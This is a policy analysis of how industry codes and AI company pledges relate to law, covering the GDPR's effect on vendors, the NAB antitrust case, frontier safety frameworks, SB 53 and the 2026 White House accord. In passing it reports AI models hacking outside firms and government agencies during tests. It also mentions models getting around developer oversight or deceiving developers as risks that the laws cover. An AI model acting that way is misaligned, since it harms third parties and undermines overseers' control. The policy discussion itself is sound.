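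Content ID also earns YouTube money. In more than 90% of its claims, copyright owners leave the video up and take a share of the advertising revenue, and YouTube keeps the rest. TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Takedown Numbers are a Mystery, But Content-ID is a ‘Cash Cow’* argues that this income easily justified the investment. A small service with little advertising would have to pay for a filter but would earn little from it.

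The law professor Tushnet warned the US Senate that only Facebook, Google and pirate sites would survive a filtering mandate. Article 17, the EU's version, places lighter duties on new, small services, which postpones the problem until they grow. This evidence shows which services would find a filter hardest to afford, but not whether the law has caused smaller services to close or YouTube's market share to rise.

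Google also didn't write Article 17. If the rule does protect YouTube from smaller rivals, YouTube will have gained from a law its industry opposed.

### Website vendors after the GDPR

Concentration is easier to measure in the market for website technology. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host files. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), a working paper later published in a journal, examines what happened to these vendors when the GDPR became enforceable on 25 May 2018.

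One study covered more than 27,000 popular sites, drawn from EU, US, Canadian and global rankings. Throughout 2018, its software repeatedly visited each site as if from France and recorded which vendors' servers the page contacted. One week after the GDPR deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline, so the law very likely caused it.

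They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. The index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, because sites tended to keep the largest vendors. It wouldn't have changed if every vendor had lost the same proportion of its customers. The table shows the four biggest categories. Its last column covers sites that had used both the leading vendor and a competitor and then dropped one of them.

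| Category | Change in vendors per site after one week | HHI before | HHI after | How often sites kept the leading vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | 348 | 436 | 98.9% (Google) |
| Hosting | −9.7% | 1,892 | 1,936 | 74.3% (Google) |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | 4,116 | 4,355 | 93.5% (Google) |
| Social media | −11.5% | 4,251 | 4,412 | 87.2% (Facebook) |

The effect was partly temporary. By the end of 2018, sites were using as many vendors as before and overall concentration had returned to its starting level, but advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The later figures are less reliable, because vendor use had been growing anyway and there was no unaffected group of sites to compare with. Weak enforcement may also have encouraged sites to bring vendors back, since regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

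Johnson and colleagues measured a vendor's market share by the number of sites it reached, not by revenue, and they had no data on prices. Their results show that small vendors lost customers faster than Google and Facebook did, but they don't show that Google and Facebook could charge more.

European legislators, not the advertising industry, wrote the GDPR, so the study shows that complying with a law can favour large firms even when they didn't write it. Websites may have kept Google because its product was better or because it seemed legally safer. The industry did write the TCF, its framework for asking visitors' consent, but that framework probably wasn't responsible for the concentration, which didn't depend on whether a site asked for consent.

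### A voluntary code that broke antitrust law

A code can restrict competition without becoming law. From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters, an American trade body, published a Television Code that limited advertising. For example, stations affiliated with a network could show at most nine and a half minutes of commercials per hour in prime time. By 1978 more than 65% of commercial stations, accounting for about 85% of viewing, subscribed to the code.

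The Justice Department sued in June 1979, arguing that competitors had raised the price of advertising time by agreeing to limit its supply. In March 1982, the federal judge Harold Greene held that one of the code's provisions was illegal in itself, with no need for a trial on its effects (Greene 1982, *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*). The provision barred advertisers from promoting two products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. An advertiser with two products therefore had to buy a full minute even if it needed only half of one, and on a popular programme the extra half minute could cost more than $100,000. Greene left the limits on advertising time and programme interruptions for trial.

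The NAB argued that the code was voluntary. Greene replied that price-fixing agreements are almost always voluntary in that sense, and that the NAB monitored stations and threatened to suspend those that broke the rules. The NAB also argued that the code spared viewers excessive advertising. Greene held that a court could consider only the effect on competition, and that only Congress could make exceptions for other public interests. His ruling is an obstacle to Maxwell and colleagues' suggestion that antitrust law should let firms agree on voluntary pollution cuts.

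The provision hurt customers more than rivals. Greene found that it fell hardest on small advertisers, who couldn't use part of a commercial for an established product to launch a new one. There is little sign that it protected the big broadcasters from smaller ones, and the code allowed independent stations more advertising time than network affiliates. The broadcasters apparently gained from their code by charging more rather than by entrenching themselves.

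The two sides settled before the trial. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982), the NAB admitted nothing but had to drop all the challenged rules and could not adopt similar ones. The NAB also planned to have Greene's ruling vacated, which limits the ruling's value as a precedent. Each broadcaster could still set its own limits, and the NAB could still lobby for a law or regulation on advertising. American antitrust law therefore gave the industry a reason to seek binding rules, because the government could impose limits that competitors couldn't legally agree on.

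The case also provides unusually direct evidence that an industry code can forestall regulation. Greene quotes a 1974 policy statement in which the FCC described the code's time limits for children's programmes as comparable to standards it would have considered adopting "in the absence of industry reform". The code probably spared broadcasters a regulation, although it later exposed them to an antitrust suit.

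### What AI policy experts worried about

In early 2024, few people who worked on AI policy seemed to think the main danger was that large AI companies favoured strict rules because start-ups couldn't afford to follow them, though that is the usual accusation against these companies. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews that January and February with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, and the researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

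Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said that AI developers weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. That reason is out of date, since the leading developers now run large businesses.

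A former congressional staffer described something closer to raising rivals' costs. A large company might want its existing practices written into law because it would have little more to spend, while its competitors would have to catch up. Voluntary texts could help by influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. That kind of influence came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel, and one expert said that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.

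Most of the interviewees didn't think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had. Seventeen interviews can show which worries were common among these experts, but not how often companies succeeded.

Later work has broadened the list of tactics without measuring their effect. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 mechanisms of influence and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types were shaping public debate and evading existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. A frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but say they didn't try to quantify how far capture occurs. News coverage is a poor sample for measuring this anyway, because journalists report conflict more than routine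 lobbying.

Both studies describe companies that mostly resist rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, similarly argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have often used existing regulation to their advantage.

### Do size thresholds protect small AI developers?

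Recent laws on frontier AI exempt smaller developers through thresholds for training computation or revenue. California's 2025 law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

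A revenue threshold protects start-ups directly. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would take less than 1% of revenue from any company subject to California's heavier duties. A leading developer that wanted to use such a law against its rivals could burden only other large companies that had been doing less than the law requires.

A threshold based on computing power exempts smaller developers only while reaching it is expensive. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed dismissed regulatory barriers to entry in an industry with "billion-dollar training runs", since a company that can pay for one can also pay for compliance. But the same number of operations gets cheaper as chips improve, so smaller developers will cross the threshold unless lawmakers raise it.

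During negotiations on the EU's AI Act, some companies also pushed for a higher computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two of the interviewees independently mentioned Mistral, a French start-up whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Mistral was a challenger trying to escape the rules, rather than an incumbent trying to impose them.

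Small developers may lose customers even if thresholds exempt them from the law. Small vendors lost business after the GDPR because websites chose to drop them. A bank might similarly prefer an AI supplier that the law requires to publish its safety practices over an exempt start-up. This is a guess, and the laws are too new for good evidence on how they affect competition.

### When shared rules help newcomers

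Rules that established firms write can also make it easier to enter a market. Greene acknowledged that standardisation can help or hurt competition. When competing products are interchangeable, it is easier for customers to compare prices, but also for sellers to fix prices.

Section 512, the American copyright safe harbour, is the best example of a helpful rule. Established companies negotiated it, and it later protected YouTube. Tushnet told the Senate that the law containing it "enables the competition that exists".

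Section 512 and a filtering mandate address the same problem but burden a new service differently. Under section 512, a service responds to the notices it receives, and a new service with few users receives few notices. A filter requires money and engineering before the service has earned much. This difference probably matters more to a new service than who drafted the rule.

Shared rules might also help unknown firms win customers' trust. If websites kept Google partly because it seemed legally safe, a respected certificate could have helped a small vendor compete. But a trade body that awards a certificate can also withhold it. NAB subscribers could display a "Seal of Good Practice", but lost it if the association suspended them. A code official admitted that the power to threaten this loss had "its own inhibiting value".

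## AI pledges that became statutory duties

The frontier AI laws with these size thresholds require large developers to do several things that many of them had already promised. The best example is publishing a policy on severe risks, which companies had done voluntarily for only two years when California made it compulsory in 2025. Older and more general AI principles had much less effect on the law.

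### From general principles to specific promises

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI and published shared tenets. Google published its own principles in June 2018. By 2019 companies, governments and civil society groups had issued 84 such statements, mostly about fairness, privacy, transparency and the explanation of automated decisions.

It is hard to find a statute that copied a company's text from this period. A principle like "be socially beneficial" is too vague to enforce. The law on explaining automated decisions came before the companies' principles. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, with a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some of these decisions. Ethics principles entered law most clearly through a public body. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 cites guidelines from an expert group that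 the European Commission had appointed and that included people from technology companies. Companies could also drop their pledges, as Google did in February 2025 when it removed its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

The promises became more specific in July 2023, when the White House obtained eight commitments from seven leading AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed a year later. The companies promised red-teaming, in which people inside and outside a company attack its models to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and develop watermarks for AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the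 companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so the signatories had reason to expect a law from the start.

Some binding requirements came quickly. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government their red-teaming results and how they protected their model weights. President Trump later revoked the order, but the voluntary commitments remained in place.

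Frontier safety frameworks go further than the White House commitments because they set out in advance what a company will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by their capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and specified safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. It credited the idea to ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

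At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

Governments helped shape both the White House and the Seoul commitments, so neither was written by industry alone. The companies did write their own frameworks.

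### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues tested the 16 signatories' compliance by dividing the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then looked for documents each company had published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

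The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and some signatories hardly developed models, so they had few weights to protect. The scoring also gives token and thorough efforts the same credit. Because companies might have done much of this anyway, the study can't show how much the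 commitments changed their behaviour.

The study does show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their word. Companies were also rated poorly on the Seoul commitments, and those ratings have a similar problem. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse.

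### From a failed bill to three state laws

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version the legislature passed would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although all three had recently promised in Seoul not to deploy models whose risks they couldn't control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice.

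The experts' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach without backing any particular bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report emphasised whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices. Wiener then expanded SB 53, a narrower bill he had introduced in January, to require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. He presented the additions as carrying out the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

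New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that June. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and KPMG reports that the negotiators designed the amendments to match many of California's provisions.

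Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that "closely mirrors" the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a lock-in effect, meaning that once one state had settled on a text the industry could accept, the others moved towards it.

The EU passed its AI Act before settling the details of how companies should comply. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to do this, which independent experts had drafted with comments from companies and others. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe the code as voluntary guidance on meeting binding duties. It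 works somewhat like a safe harbour, but following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Which promises passed into law

The table compares the White House and Seoul commitments with the three state laws and the EU code.

| | Pledges, 2023–24 | California | New York, as amended | Illinois | EU code |
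|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Promised in Seoul | Required | Required | Required | Full text to the regulator; public summary where needed |
| Test for severe risks | Promised | Publish a summary with each new model | Similar to California | Similar to California | Required |
| Report incidents to a regulator | No specific duty | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Same as California | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
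| Outside assessment | External red-teaming | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Annual compliance audit | Required, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | None | Yes | Relies mainly on existing EU law |
| Halt if the risk is too high | Promised in Seoul | No general duty | In the original bill, then dropped | No general duty | Proceed only if the company judges the risk acceptable |

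The pledge to publish a framework became law in California almost unchanged. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics a framework must cover. Several also appear in the Seoul commitments, including internal governance, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and measures to reduce risk. California added risks from models that a company uses internally but hasn't released, such as the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight.

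The state adopted the companies' testing practice without setting a standard for it. A large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and publish a summary of the results when it releases a new model. It can put the summary in its system card, a document that the leading companies already published with new models. The law doesn't specify the tests, so a developer with an undemanding framework could comply by running weak ones.

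The duty to report incidents went beyond the pledges. The companies had promised the White House to share information about risks, but not to report accidents to a regulator by a deadline. But California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a model broke into an outside database without causing injury or enormous damage, that would probably not count, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

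The EU's duty to report AI incidents has a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends heavily on one unclear definition. It notes that OpenAI did not file a report with the EU's AI Office about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

Companies had also promised external red-teaming, but legislators struggled to make outside assessment compulsory. CSIS reports that New York removed it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California added it to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it. Only Illinois kept it, in a law requiring annual audits of whether large developers comply, which isn't quite the same as checking whether their models are safe. The EU code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company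 can't find suitable experts.

Neither set of pledges includes whistleblower protection. In California, it came from legislators, with the expert group's support. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have covered some contractors too. CSIS lists the RAISE Act as the only one of the three state laws without such protection. Legislators removed it from an early version of the bill.

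The promise to halt had the least success in the United States. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but neither ban became law. Legislators also dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to fully shut down a model, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. The decision was consistent with the company's Seoul promise, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it, and another company might have released the model. American legislators therefore enacted the promises that companies found easiest to keep and left out the one most likely to make them withhold a product. The EU code does contain a condition for halting, but each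 company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

### Enforcing rules that companies write themselves

All three states rely on enforced self-regulation. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework. If the company breaks its own rules, California's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. The law also prohibits materially false statements about whether a company has followed its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

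In 1982, the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation, in which a government agency would approve each company's rules or send them back if they were too weak. California's law requires a framework to cover certain topics, but no official has to approve its contents. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois version to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it.

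Under SB 53, a company's framework binds only the company that wrote it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It preferred the original RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards regardless of what a company had written. It also wanted federal agencies to set minimum standards, drawing on the best practices that emerge from industry commitments, which could eventually make one company's good practice binding on its competitors.

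The companies had been revising their frameworks before any of these laws took effect, weakening them in some ways and extending them in others. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That September, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation.

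The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that pausing would do little good if competitors carried on. The new policy still allows delays, but in narrower circumstances.

SB 53 had taken effect the month before, but it lets developers make such changes without permission. A developer that materially alters its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company that separates the two documents can keep its more ambitious promises out of the one the state enforces. It still can't make materially false statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

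A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, as with website privacy policies. SB 53 limits this by requiring every large developer to publish something on each required topic, but a vague statement is still safer for the company than a precise one.

Still, when the law requires a company to follow its own policy, an apparent breach can become a legal matter. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the relevant wording was ambiguous. The meaning of that wording could decide whether OpenAI had broken state law, whereas a year earlier the dispute would have been about its reputation.

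### Did the laws draw on the pledges?

The evidence is unusually direct for the duty to publish a framework. In the findings at the start of California's SB 53, the legislature states that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. It says it acted because not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The FTC reasoned similarly about website privacy in 2000, but Congress did not pass a law in response.

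Companies described the laws in much the same way. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* reports that Anthropic made a similar point about the Illinois bill, which OpenAI also supported. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI called the spread of near-identical state laws "reverse federalism" and endorsed them as the basis for a national standard. Companies that want legislators to go no further have an interest in describing a bill as existing practice, but the legislature's own findings support that description here.

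People outside industry also shaped California's SB 53. The idea for the frameworks came partly from a non-profit. The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project) and no companies. The law's computing threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order.

Legislators had also tried to pass stricter rules first, in SB 1047. That bill required a written safety protocol too, so the frameworks' influence doesn't explain why California ended up with so little else. Lobbying explains more of it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that pressure from the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed.

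CSIS considers it misleading to look for a single source. It describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on the voluntary texts, the state bills and the EU code between 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University helped write the California expert report, the EU code's transparency rules and the study of the White House commitments. Because the same people worked on several texts, similar wording in two of them shows little about which influenced the other.

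Even so, this is a strong case of codification. The frameworks existed first, legislators cited them, and the law made them compulsory. No one can know whether California would otherwise have passed a stricter law or none. The frameworks gave Newsom and the companies something they could accept after the veto, which may have made a law both more likely and less demanding.

### Watermarks

The White House commitments on watermarking also have counterparts in law. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) compares them with California's SB 942 and the EU's AI Act. SB 942 calls for disclosures that are very difficult to remove, and the AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Both laws limit the duty to what is technically feasible, and neither defines how much editing a mark must survive.

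Nemecek and colleagues tested four watermarking systems from Google and Meta on a small set of outputs. The text and audio detectors recognised 9 of 10 originals but only 1 of 20 versions altered by changes such as paraphrasing or a different playback speed. The image and video detectors recognised all 10 originals and 19 of 20 altered versions. A legal duty to watermark text may therefore achieve little for now, even if companies comply.

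The pledge is also less likely to have shaped these laws than the safety frameworks are to have shaped SB 53. China's rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023, six months before the White House commitments, and in 2021 the European Commission had already proposed requiring people to disclose deepfakes.

### How the laws stand

By December 2026, only California's law had been in force long enough to test. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. California's first public summary of incident reports is due the same day, so outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported.

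Assessments of the state laws are fairly favourable, including from people who usually distrust regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the generally pro-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It argues that the laws hold developers to their safety commitments.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They call it a critical first step, but think California needs better ways to check companies' claims, must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Like the laws, the report came out of a small community. One author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the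 state agency that receives California's incident reports, and one adviser to the report now works at OpenAI.

The three states have left room for a federal law. Developers can satisfy certain state duties by meeting equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California this applies to incident reports. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework in June 2026, and Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines it clause by clause. The White House has so far preferred a voluntary accord with leading developers, which Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation.

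California is reconsidering some requirements it left out of its AI laws. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new state law that creates a class of government-approved auditors but doesn't require developers to use them. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, whether to make independent verification mandatory and whether to require kill switches. He had rejected a kill-switch requirement two years earlier when he vetoed SB 1047.

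## AI pledges offered in place of a statute

On 29 September 2026, after a White House lunch, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. Three states had passed laws on frontier AI by then, but Congress had not. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the document's title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, though many reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

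The companies were under unusual pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their models had hacked other firms, and even government agencies, during supposedly controlled tests, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). In a poll that month, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

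Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have been the pledge's main author. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before, where he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape it. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, but two news organisations each found several.

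The accord is therefore closer to a purely industry-written text than the 2023 commitments, which the White House had asked the companies to make. Meta's role is striking because a year earlier it had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which, unlike the accord, is tied to binding duties.

### What the companies promised

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some dates with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

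| | Commitment, September 2026 | Deadline, agreed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Team in place by 31 December |
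| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The controls must cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The auditor checks whether these controls are "operating as intended", so a company with undemanding controls could pass. The deadlines do little to help, because each company writes its own minimum standards and can hire its auditor a month before those standards exist.

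*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had already promised to. The most substantial addition is the outside auditor, since Illinois's is the only one of the state laws that requires an audit. But under the accord the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas the state laws require developers to publish their frameworks.

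The accord's design resembles American law on listed companies' accounts. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires internal financial controls and an independent audit committee, and at larger companies an outside auditor must examine the controls. The act also created a body that sets standards for auditors and inspects their work, and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false reports. The accord has counterparts to the controls, the auditor and the committee, but no equivalent of the inspectors or the criminal penalties. A legislature that wanted to codify the accord could use the act as a model.

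A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the December deadlines as binding but says the consequences of missing one are unknown. The FTC could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with website privacy policies. However, Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

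More than 30 people attended, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, but neither company signed. Microsoft is developing its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Malhotra and colleagues found that people's demand for a law falls mainly when a whole industry joins a programme. If that holds here, the missing signatures could limit the accord's effect on opinion. They may matter less if few voters know who signed.

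### The arguments over the accord

Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". The companies went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, while California's SB 53 took almost nine months to pass, after the governor had vetoed an earlier bill.

Supporters also argue that voluntary rules leave room to adapt. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in making models safer. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, went much further, comparing the lunch to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that set up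 the postwar economic order.

Speaker Johnson gave some support to the argument for flexibility when he told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals a House task force on AI had made less than two years earlier. If those proposals really became outdated that fast, a detailed statute might have too. But this is a weak reason not to codify the accord itself. A legal duty to hire an auditor and set up a board committee doesn't depend on how models work, so it probably wouldn't have become outdated in that time.

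The critics mostly object to the lack of enforcement. "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked in an interview carried by New Vision. He thought that an audit was the document's strongest measure but wouldn't stop further hacking incidents. He also said that companies can't simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation are growing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when more capable models will do more damage if they go wrong. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

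Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, had made a milder version of this case two weeks before the signing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, he said voluntary commitments were a start but would need enforceable standards and independent oversight. Even the signatories were restrained. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", and Elon Musk joked that the executives had agreed to grade each other's homework.

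A *New York Times* report on the day of the signing gave the critics some evidence. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the newspaper revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI already had staff who could see the problem but lacked authority. The accord does commit each company to "empower" its internal team and have it report to a board committee. Whether that would have changed the outcome depends on how willing the committee is to overrule the chief executive, which the accord leaves to each company.

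### Forestalling or deadlock

Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of safety failures. Whether it forestalled legislation depends on what Congress would otherwise have done.

The accord's timing is consistent with companies offering pledges in place of a statute. They acted when public worry was high and elections were five weeks away. On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, though the United States did not join them. The idea for the accord also came out of a conversation with the Speaker, who has more control than anyone over which bills reach a vote in the House. The administration said openly that it preferred voluntary pledges. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the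 vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Still, it is hard to find a law that the accord could have stopped. Members of Congress had proposed some. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have made developers submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. But Duball writes that Congress was at an impasse when the companies signed, and Johnson himself called consensus "elusive".

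Trump was another obstacle to a statute, which would have needed his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Hours before the accord, he promised that the government wouldn't limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails".

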